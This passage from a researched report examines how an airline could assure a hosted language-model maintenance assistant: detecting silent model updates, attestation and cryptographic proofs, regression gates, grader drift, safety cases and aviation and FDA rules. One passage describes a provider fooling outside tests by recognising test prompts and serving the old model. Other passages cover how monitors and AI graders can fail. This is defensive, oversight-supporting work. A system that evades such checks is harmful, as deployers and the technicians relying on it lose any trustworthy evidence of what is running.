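3. Later, collect three new answers to each prompt and compare how often each token appears.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog explained one of them. The company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

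The table compares the three methods. AUROC here is the chance that a changed model gets a higher distance than an unchanged one. The scores are only roughly comparable because they come from two overlapping collections of small models that the researchers deliberately altered. The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices.

| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text of the answers | Log probabilities | First token, at the lowest temperature |
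| Answers compared | 10 old and 10 new for each of 25 prompts | 10 old and 10 new for one prompt | 50 old and 3 new for each of 5 prompts |
| Statistical test | Permutation test on matching tokens | Permutation test on average log probabilities | Threshold on the change in token frequencies |
| Hourly sampling for a year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| AUROC for small changes | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

B3IT depends on the small rounding differences that make answers vary at temperature zero, so it would probably stop working if a provider switched to a repeatable mode. It also requires the customer to set the temperature, which newer Claude models don't allow. Some services hide the first token when a model reasons before answering. If the airline's model has these restrictions and returns no log probabilities, comparing samples of text may be the only one of the three methods available. If the assistant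 also chooses between software tools, the airline could compare those choices, as *AgentProv* (2026) proposes. Small changes to a prompt rarely affect which tool a model picks, so a shift in its choices is more likely to mean that the model has changed.

### How many alarms would be false?

A test that runs every hour runs 8,760 times a year. If the airline raises an alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, it should expect about 88 false alarms a year. In the log-probability study, there were 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, even if the test caught every real change, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine, and engineers would soon ignore the alarms.

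The airline can remove most false alarms by testing again. If a second, independent test also has a 1% chance of a false alarm, both tests will give false alarms together about once in 10,000 tests, or 0.9 times a year. To be independent, the second test needs new answers and a separate reference sample. The airline must collect both reference samples during the assessment, because it can't get more answers from the old system after a change.

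Very small samples cause false alarms too. If a prompt has two equally likely answers and nothing has changed, three new answers will all match a quarter of the time, which makes it look as if one answer has become more likely. B3IT therefore combines five prompts. In the field trial, the researchers also counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

The log-probability field study used a much stricter rule. It compared the latest 24 hourly readings with the 24 before them, and reported a change only if the distance was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule makes false alarms unlikely but can miss smaller changes, so some may have occurred at OpenAI even though the study found none there. Comparing one day with the next can also miss gradual drift, so the airline should compare each new sample with the ones it saved during the assessment.

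### Evidence from inside the service

A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly, but they doubt that outside tests could prove a model's identity if the provider is determined to deceive the customer. Such proof requires evidence from the machines that run the model.

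The easiest such evidence to produce is a content hash, a short code that two people can compare to confirm that they have the same model. A reproducible build does the same for software, because compiling the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Hashing takes very little computation, and anyone who has the files can do it without trusting anyone else. But a hash on a provider's website doesn't show which file its servers are using, so the airline would still have to trust the provider.

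Attested hardware can link the hash to an answer. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs statements linking that hash to each input, system prompt and output. The airline could compare the hash with the one recorded during its assessment without seeing the weights.

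The airline would then have to trust the chip maker, including its keys and firmware, and the method works only on certain processors (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Ristea and Mavroudis add that the method doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

Attestation need not slow a server much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an output loss of about 1–3% on well-configured servers, but 30–40% with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed, not security. In independent tests, Cai and colleagues found a similar loss of 2.9% on an older GPU handling 64 requests at once. Providers would also have to do substantial engineering work to offer attestation.

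Attestation shows which software ran, not whether it worked properly. When Anthropic removed the workaround that had been hiding its compiler bug, attestation could have revealed the change in software, but not that answers would get worse. The airline might also receive a new measurement after every routine update, the same problem it would have with OpenAI's fingerprints.

### Proving a single answer

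With a cryptographic proof, the airline would have to trust only the mathematics and the checking software, not the provider or the chip maker. The provider would first publish a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights. With each answer, it would then supply a proof that the answer was computed from those weights. The airline could check this proof without having the weights.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for 6.4 cents. The airline would pay $32 a day to prove 500 requests of that length. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and lists slowdowns of about 10 to 1,000 times where developers reported them.

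However, Sable's proofs cover answers from a version of the model rewritten to use only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary between runs. On a standard text, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, so the airline would have to assess and use the rewritten version. Sable also doesn't suit closed models, because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. The airline alone would generate that many in 40 days. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion weights, but by default each proof checks only one token.

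Song's prototype checks random parts of the calculation that the provider actually ran, so it doesn't need the whole-number version. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many checks. Such checks could expose a provider that switches to a cheaper model, but they wouldn't reliably catch a single altered torque value.

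### Running an open model

The airline could avoid depending on a provider by running an open model on its own computers. It could record the hash of the weights, freeze the serving software, use repeatable settings and keep the model for as long as it wanted. It would still have to trust its own staff and equipment, and the model might be less capable than the best closed one.

Solberg's figures imply a rental price of about $2.50 an hour for a GPU that can run a model with 32 billion weights. That is about $22,000 a year, or 12 cents a question for an assistant that answers 500 a day. Spare equipment, security and the engineers to run it would cost extra, probably much more than the GPU.

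### Which changes matter?

Hashes, attestation and the statistical tests can reveal changes that make no difference to the airline. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two services' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on a programming test. Rewording can produce a large distance without making an answer less correct. A dangerous change can also produce a small distance. If a 50-token answer changes only from 40 newton-metres to 54, it may still match the old answer in 49 positions.

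The airline therefore also needs regression tests, which check whether things that used to work still do. Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down the behaviour they require, group the tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails a group, a step they call a compatibility gate. Their example for a programming assistant requires at least 95% of database programs to pass, every structured output to have the right format, and no security violations. Because each group has its own limit, an update can be blocked for getting worse in one group even if its average result improves.

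An invented gate for the maintenance assistant might use 300 questions:

| Risk | Questions | Block the update if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | 150 about torques and pressures, including recent revisions | Any value differs from the current manual |
| Missing warnings | 60 about procedures that can injure someone | Any required warning is missing |
| Agreeing with a mistake | 50 in which the technician suggests a wrong value | The assistant accepts any of them |
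| Unreadable output | 40 whose answers other software must read | Any answer has the wrong format |

Repeating the same questions helps a customer check whether the model has changed, though it adds little to an estimate of the failure rate. If the verdict on a question reverses, something in the system may have changed.

Chishti and colleagues tried their approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Results changed more between models on tasks that required structured data than on password and database tasks. One database program from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so randomness could also explain the failure. They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and that nobody yet has a systematic way to tell whether a set of prompts covers the important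 risks.

A gate works best when the airline has requested a fixed snapshot and can choose when to replace it. The airline can run the 300 questions first and spend 250 hours marking the full test only if the new model passes. After a silent update, the new version will be answering technicians before anyone can test it. In that case, the airline's software should suspend the assistant once an alarm is confirmed and send technicians to the manual until engineers have run the 300 questions.

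Passing the 300 questions would not restore the original claim of fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. Even if the questions were a random sample, 300 clean results would support only a failure rate below 1 in 100. The airline could resume service with extra inspections, but to make the original claim again it would need either convincing evidence that the change couldn't affect the answers or another full test. If suspected changes were as frequent as in the log-probability study, repeating the full test after each one would take about 215 hours of marking a year.

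## How do the problems combine, and can system design contain them?

The airline now has a partial remedy for each of the five problems, but each remedy depends on conditions that another problem can remove. Writing out the assurance case for the assistant makes these dependencies easier to see.

### The case for the maintenance assistant

- Claim: the assistant gives dangerous wrong answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions from technicians working on the current fleet. "The assistant" means a named model snapshot with the airline's present prompt, confidence threshold, search software and manuals.
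- Argument: an assistant that failed on 1 in 1,000 questions or more would get through 2,995 random questions without a dangerous answer at most 5% of the time.
- Evidence: 2,995 marked answers, none of them dangerous.
- Assumptions: the questions are a random draw from real use and are new to the model, the markers catch every dangerous answer, and the assistant in service is the one the airline tested.

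The argument uses simple arithmetic, so its weak points are its assumptions. Varying outputs do the least damage because the arithmetic allows for them. If we don't know what data the model was trained on, we can't be sure that the test questions are new to it. The confidence threshold determines which answers technicians see, so if the model starts scoring its answers differently, the assistant may show answers that it would have withheld during the test.

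The airline uses explanations to look for faults too rare for the test to find, such as the outdated torque values that the engineer found by editing passages. If such edits show that the model takes its values from the manual, they are good evidence, but only about that version of the model. After an update, the model is no longer the one the airline tested, so most of the other evidence no longer applies either.

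| Remedy | What it relies on | How another problem undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free test | The same assistant before and after | The provider updates the model |
| Reusing the test after an update | Questions the new version has not seen | The provider may have trained on them |
| Confidence threshold | Scores that keep their meaning | An update changes which answers get high scores |
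| Editing the manual to see whether answers follow it | A model that keeps using the passages in the same way | The next version may rely more on memory |
| An AI grader, to save marking time | A grader that keeps its standards | The grader's provider can update it too |

Old test questions can lose their value quickly, because a newer model may have seen them in training. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, showed two versions of the open model Qwen a set of research proposals. The newer version recognised 29% of them and the older one 12%. This doesn't prove that the proposals were in the training data, since a model can sometimes reconstruct a title it has never seen, but a tester would have to take the possibility seriously.

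The airline can get fresh questions from its own technicians. While the old version keeps answering, the software can send a copy of each question to the new version. At 500 questions a day, it would take six days to collect 2,995. These questions would match real use, at least for that week's work, and the new version could not have trained on them if its training had already finished. This works only if both versions are available at once, so it doesn't help after a silent update.

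Marking takes much longer, about 250 hours for each retest. If an important part of the assistant changed every month, marking would take 3,000 hours a year, nearly the full-time work of two experts.

Testing several models until one passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose the airline tries ten candidate models, each of which gives dangerous answers to exactly 1 in 1,000 questions. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. An airline that selects a model this way should set a stricter test for each candidate, which requires marking even more answers.

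### Confidence scores after an update

A confidence score can seem reliable overall and still fail on the questions that an update affects. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using successive training versions of three open models. They selected the quiz questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong, and checked whether confidence changed along with correctness.

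For one model, a score based on agreement among its possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a method trained on the later versions themselves, with AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.890 over all the questions. On the questions where the outcome had changed, the agreement score had an AUROC of only 0.760, against 0.825 for the trained method.

They also tried reusing each question's old confidence score for the new version. The AUROC stayed above 0.8 overall, because most questions remain as easy or as hard as they were. On questions where the answer went from right to wrong or the reverse, it was exactly 0.5, no better than chance, because the score stayed the same. An airline that checked only the overall figure could conclude that its old scores still worked.

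Using a separate model to judge the answers did not solve the problem. A fixed judge with 8 billion weights matched the specially trained method on a model of similar size, but fell increasingly behind on stronger models, where it could produce fewer of the correct answers itself. Signals inside a model can also be specific to one version. A method trained on the last version of one model had an AUROC of 0.885 on that version but 0.671 on an early one. Engineers who have validated an internal signal as an explanation on one version should validate it again on the next.

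These versions were training stages of small models, and they may differ from each other more than a hosted model differs from its next update. The experiment shows one way confidence scores can fail, but not how often provider updates cause that failure. Wang and colleagues found that training a confidence method on several versions at once made it more robust, but this requires access to those versions.

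Smaller changes can also make a threshold unreliable. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds meant to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. Changing the prompt could break the guarantee, and a few hundred newly marked examples restored it. But that limit is 100 times the airline's target, so the airline would still need its full test.

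A new threshold may also leave more questions unanswered. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gives an idea of how many, although it compares languages instead of model versions. Thresholds that gave 95% accuracy in English let models answer 85% of the questions on average. Restoring 95% accuracy in other languages reduced that to 73%.

### When the grader changes

The airline could save 250 hours by having another language model mark the answers, but it would then depend on two models that can change. If the share of answers marked dangerous suddenly rises, the assistant may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter.

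Zhang and Yang measured what happens when a team replaces a grader with its next version. They had pairs of versions from three open model families score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Mistral Small version gave the same single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the old version's top 30%. Most of that turnover was noise, because scoring the proposals twice with the same version would have changed about 45% of the selection. But the scores did become less useful, and someone who read only the comments would have had no reason to suspect it, because the new Mistral version still wrote specific comments about each proposal.

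A newer grader can also be stricter than its predecessor, as GPT-5.5 was compared with GPT-5.4. Zhang and Yang therefore propose an audit of about 200 scores before a team starts using a new grader. If most of the scores are the same, the team should reject the grader. If the ranking has changed, it should score everything again or keep the old grader. If all the scores have only moved up or down, it can adjust them. Zhang and Yang set the exact limits after seeing some of their data, but the rules then gave sensible diagnoses for two further pairs of models.

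*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell, during normal operation, whether the grader or the product has changed. The team keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already marked, and the grader regularly marks some of them again. Changes to the product cannot affect these answers, so if the grader's marks move away from the human ones, the grader has changed.

Li's method avoids the false alarms that come from repeated testing. In a simplified version, the software bets imaginary money that the grader has changed. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair or worse, so the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. In Li's experiments, the method detected a real change of grader in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on recent scores, gave false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.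 However, when both the product and the grader seem to have changed, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader, so engineers still have to check for a real decline in the product afterwards.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged grader can become less accurate when the kinds of answers it marks change. A new version of the assistant may make mistakes that the old one never made. Rewriting the grader's instructions to catch those mistakes can make it miss others it used to catch.

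The airline can still save time by having the grader pass only suspicious answers to an expert. If it flags 300 of the 2,995, the expert needs 25 hours to mark them. But the airline first has to show that the grader rarely misses a dangerous answer. If the grader catches every one of 299 known dangerous answers, the airline can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of that kind. If only 1 in 1,000 answers is dangerous, however, collecting 299 real examples would take about 20 months. Engineers would have to invent most of them, and the result would cover only the kinds of mistake they had thought of.

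### A safety case for a changing model

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose an outline for a safety case that its owner revises with each update. The main claim in their outline is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update, and it has four kinds of support:

- The owner followed a procedure for making changes and can return to the old version.
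- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the old version.
- Indicators measured in service stay within limits that the owner set in advance.
- Records show who checked and approved the revised case.

This checklist is useful for the airline, but the second item is too weak by itself. Suppose the old version gave no dangerous answers to 300 questions and the new one gives three, a rate ten times the airline's limit. Under a standard test, such a split has about a 12% chance of occurring even if the two versions are equally safe, so the decline is not statistically significant. An update can therefore pass because the test is too small to detect the harm. The airline should instead set the largest increase in dangerous answers it would accept and require evidence that the real increase is smaller.

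If the airline compares each version only with the one before it, it can also miss a gradual decline. If each update makes dangerous answers 10% more common and no test detects it, the rate will have more than doubled after eight updates. The airline therefore has to keep checking new versions against its original limit of 1 in 1,000.

Lee and colleagues tested part of their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders. Two human reviewers normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. Bids have no definitively correct scores, so the team asked whether the new arrangement was at least as consistent as the old one. On 200 synthetic cases, the reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, and the team had set a limit of 5%.

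The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case out of 200, so it is not evidence that the AI improved the process. Consistency is also weak evidence of correctness, since two reviewers can make the same mistake. The airline can judge correctness better because it can compare most answers with a manual. The case study used a different outline, for systems without known right answers, and did not test any model update, so the outline for changing models is still a proposal.

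Keeping such a case up to date would also require a lot of automation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that live systems can produce more evidence than a team can process, and that there are no common standards for revising the argument automatically. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, release controls and audit records for machine learning. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production. The tools rarely linked a warning from a live system to the version that caused it, the person accountable and the evidence that needed revision.

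### Trusting the model or building around it

All the work described so far tries to justify trust in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective and contrast it with a dependability perspective, which places as little trust in the AI as possible. Engineers who take the dependability perspective surround the AI with simpler, well-understood parts and base the assurance case mainly on those parts. Engineers have used similar methods to build critical systems around commercial software whose origins they couldn't examine. Real designs usually fall between the two perspectives.

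The clearest example is a drone that has to stay inside a permitted area. An AI can fly it while conventional navigation software checks the drone's position and takes over if it approaches the boundary. The claim that the drone stays inside the area then depends on the navigation software and the override, so the provider could replace the AI every week without weakening that claim.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar design for vehicles and robots, with a simpler, verified controller as the backup. It proposes using AI models to assist with planning and design, and checking their output independently wherever engineers can define correctness precisely. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure how well the whole design works.

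### Four safeguards for the assistant

The airline could combine four safeguards. None depends on knowing how the model works.

**Restricted outputs.** For a torque question, the model could be limited to returning the number of a passage in the manual, and ordinary software would then display the value and the page. The model would have no way to show a technician a value from an old forum post. The cited page would also be the true source of the value.

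**Independent checks.** When the model writes a longer answer, a program can compare every torque and pressure with the manual and confirm that the answer includes all the required warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that how a system produced an output doesn't matter if the output passes a sufficiently good check. Aviation applies this principle to some development tools, which need less scrutiny if engineers verify all of the tools' output. The program should withhold any answer it can't read. Otherwise, a change in how the model writes units could disable the check without anyone noticing.

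When a check fails, the confidence score is too low, or the model may have changed, the assistant can fall back on having the technician search the manual in the ordinary way. This works only if technicians stay practised at using the manual and the maintenance schedule leaves time for it.

**Human review.** A second technician can inspect the work before the aircraft flies. Of the four safeguards, only this one can catch almost any kind of mistake, including a plausible answer to the wrong question.

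| Safeguard | Problems it reduces most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted outputs | Varying outputs, unknown training data, unfaithful explanations, updates | The model picks the wrong passage |
| Independent checks | Unknown training data, misleading confidence scores, updates | The manual doesn't contain the answer |
| Fallback | Misleading confidence scores, updates | Nothing triggers the fallback |
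| Human review | All five, to some extent | The reviewer trusts the answer too much |

The checks can also warn of an update. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counting minor violations in service, such as a self-driving car passing within a metre of a pedestrian, because these can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the airline's program normally blocks five answers a day. If nothing has changed, an alarm set to go off at 15 blocked answers in a day would do so only about once in 12 years. This alarm responds directly to mistakes that matter, unlike a statistical test of wording.

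Good design can also make retests much shorter. Suppose 80% of questions ask for values listed in the manual. If the technician confirms the part number, conventional software can look up these values with a negligible failure rate, and the model answers only the other 20% of questions. To keep dangerous answers below 1 in 1,000 overall, the airline then needs to show that fewer than 1 in 200 of the model's answers are dangerous. That takes 598 questions and about 50 hours of marking instead of 250. But technicians with unusual problems would bear all the remaining risk, and could get dangerous answers up to five times as often as the overall figure suggests. The airline might reasonably set a stricter limit for them.

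### Where the safeguards run out

Many maintenance questions have no easy independent check. If a technician describes an unusual vibration and asks what to inspect first, no table contains the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar difficulty with self-driving cars. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit a known object, but it depends on a learned system to recognise the object. The assistant's checker likewise depends on the search software to find the passage for the right fitting.

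A second language model could check the free-text advice, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous answers to 1 in 100 questions and the checker misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. Then 1 in 10,000 questions would lead to an undetected dangerous answer. If the checker instead misses at least half of the dangerous answers because it makes the same mistakes as the assistant, at least 1 in 200 questions would.

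Such overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Choosing a checker from another developer should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that no feasible test can prove two systems fail independently. They would use diverse systems to reduce the demands on a conventional safeguard, not to replace it.

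Extra checks help only if designers decide in advance what happens when the checks disagree. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path. For the airline, the safest rule is to withhold an answer whenever two checks disagree, although technicians may stop using an assistant that often does this.

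Retrying also makes it more likely that a wrong answer will pass the check. Some systems return a rejected answer to the model and ask for another until one passes. Suppose each wrong answer has an independent 1% chance of passing. If the model produces 20 wrong answers in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Stopping after three attempts reduces this to about 3%. Even without retries, the chance reaches about 18% after four days if the model produces five wrong answers a day.

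Human reviewers have their own weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby report that people supervising automated systems tend either to ignore them or to trust them completely. Fluent, well-organised text probably makes excessive trust more likely. People can also stick to a wrong idea despite the evidence in front of them. In the 1989 Kegworth crash in England, which killed 47 people, the pilots shut down the working engine of a Boeing 737 because smoke in the cabin would have pointed to that engine on the earlier models they knew. Several instruments correctly showed that the other engine had failed.

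A second signature is therefore most useful when the second technician looks up the torque in the manual before seeing the assistant's answer. If she only checks that the answer looks right, she may repeat the first technician's mistake. The airline can compare the two methods by planting wrong answers in exercises on a training aircraft. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100, the airline should not assume that they would do better in the hangar, where dangerous answers are much rarer and unexpected.

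## What do regulators and certifiers accept today?

Even if the airline restricts what its assistant can output, checks the answers automatically and has a second technician look up every torque value, it needs to know whether a regulator would accept these safeguards. As of December 2026, aviation and medical regulators have not finished their rules for generative AI, and the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses. Companies can already buy voluntary certificates, but customers can easily assume that a certificate covers more than the certifier examined.

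### Aviation leaves generative AI for later

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It presents them as its response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements EASA is responsible for bringing into aviation law. The proposal covers systems that learn from data and that either assist people or work in a team with them. It does not cover generative AI, which EASA plans to add later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not published its replies as of September. A second proposal, adapting the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come.

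An applicant would have to show that a system performs its intended function within its operational domain. EASA (2026) gave a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators questions to ask applicants, including how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance gets worse in service. The airline could answer the questions about tests and monitoring, but it could not say how the provider of a hosted model selected the training data. EASA also expects configuration control, but the provider controls the model's configuration.

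Engineers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, but this measure loses its value with any neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input uses all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. In its guidance, EASA therefore asks for evidence about the data, the training and how well the model handles new cases. According to the paper, EASA initially planned to accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at Levels A and B, the two most critical.

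Under that guidance, the applicant must also analyse which parts of the assurance to repeat if the hardware or software that runs the model changes. An airline could do this for a model on its own computers, but the customer of a hosted model seldom learns of such changes.

The FAA has worked from individual projects instead of writing general rules first. In one, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is only Level D. Collins described the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could satisfy existing requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA's first approvals will be for models that stay fixed in use. The project shows that an aviation regulator can accept learned software, but unlike the airline, Collins controlled its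 network's data and version.

### Does EASA's newest draft admit language models?

In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of binding rules. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons from explicit facts and rules) and operations with no human present. The announcement does not mention language models.

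A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that under the draft, EASA would consider off-the-shelf language models if the application is not too critical and the applicant carefully evaluates their performance. The post summarises only the opening chapters and doesn't give the limits, so an airline should read the relevant passage in the draft before planning around it. The final version may differ, because EASA took comments until August.

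The same post describes two other ideas that could help the airline. An applicant could gather experience through "shadow operations", in which the system handles real work but nobody acts on its output. The airline could collect its 2,995 test answers this way before any technician relied on one. EASA might also lower the required assurance by one level if a system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

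The programme of EASA's AI conference in September 2026 included research into language models, AVweb reports, but this does not amount to approving their use. Even the standards for simpler learned systems are unfinished. ED-324/ARP6983, the joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation, is planned for publication at the end of 2026, according to slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

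### Tools whose output somebody checks

The airline's most promising option may be to have regulators treat the assistant as a tool. Regulators sometimes require tool qualification, which means showing that people can rely on a tool for a particular job. EASA told the Asia-Pacific regulators that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

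This approach avoids most of the five problems. If a technician checks every torque value against the current manual, it matters much less where the model learned the value, how confident it was, or whether the provider recently updated the model.

But "fully" and "independently" are demanding conditions. Checking one answer in ten is not full verification. A second technician who sees the assistant's answer before opening the manual is not very independent. A program that checks the values in a procedure must also look for missing steps to verify the whole output. If a technician asks what might be causing an unusual vibration, there may be nothing to check the answer against. The airline would then need the assistant to be qualified, and EASA has no finished method for qualifying a hosted language model.

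Full verification can also take more time than the assistant saves. At three minutes an answer, checking 500 answers a day takes 25 hours. The rule therefore works best for tasks in which an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the right procedure among thousands of pages. A technician can quickly confirm that the page applies to the aircraft in front of her.

### Medicine has cleared at least one device

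The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats patients. It has cleared at least one device that uses a language model, a prescription device called UpDoc that helps adults manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 and the company announced this six months later, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). The company describes UpDoc as the first cleared software device whose language model talks to patients. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes that claim to the company, not to the FDA.

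According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, one part of UpDoc's software talks to the patient and records blood glucose, meals and symptoms, while a separate part carries out dosing instructions that a physician has defined. The model therefore doesn't have to generate a dose, just as the maintenance assistant doesn't have to generate a torque value if it can only point to a page. It could still cause a wrong dose by recording a reading incorrectly. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 150 and the software records 250, the dosing part will apply the physician's rule to the wrong number.

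The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance is evidence that the FDA will accept a language model in a narrow role. A hospital can infer little from it about a chatbot that gives open-ended medical advice.

Two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, from Cognita and Aidoc, received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026. The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the device, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

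### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper shows what evidence the agency might ask for, but it sets no requirements, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) emphasises.

The FDA suggests first judging a device's risk by how strongly the software directs someone towards an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the risk is highest when software acts by itself and errors have serious consequences. Conversations are hard to place on this scale because a chatbot may begin by explaining what a symptom means and end by telling the patient to stop taking a medicine. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered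 Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to assess whole conversations, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive.

The FDA would then test a device's competence in two stages, benchmarking and clinical confirmation (FDA, 2026), an idea loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. Clinical confirmation could involve a full clinical study or something lighter, such as running the device in a hospital without letting its output affect care (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, 2026).

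The comparison with doctors has limits. An examination is useful evidence about a doctor partly because someone who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones. A language model may pass the same examination and then fail at something simple, or it may have seen the questions in training. The second stage is therefore essential, especially for rare conditions that a benchmark may leave out.

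After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer might repeat the original benchmarks, watch for drift, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that the FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. That would save money but bring back the problem that an AI grader can itself change or make the same mistakes as the device.

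The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients could get useful devices sooner, and real use reveals problems that trials did not include. But monitoring finds a fault only after the device has exposed patients to it. In *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), Yesil Science complains that the federal government is already letting medical AI reach patients before its safety is proven, though UpDoc's clearance shows that this is not true of every device.

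*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds of organisations and individuals sent comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes lobbying by groups representing doctors and other health-care providers. These groups want the makers of the devices to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is strong when a hospital buys a finished product, but less complete when the maker rents its model from another company, since the maker may then know little more than the hospital about the training data or the latest update.

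### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already has one good way to handle updates. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer asks the agency to approve certain future changes along with the device. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making the change and testing it, with the results it must achieve.
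3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the risks will be controlled.

If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

Suppose a company sells software that drafts X-ray reports using a hosted model. Its plan might let it switch to a newer snapshot from the same provider if the new version detects every urgent finding in 299 unseen cases. That would support a miss rate below 1 in 100 for cases of that kind. If the new version misses one, the company keeps the old version and looks for the cause. The FDA reviews the test once, and the company can use it for several updates, with new cases each time.

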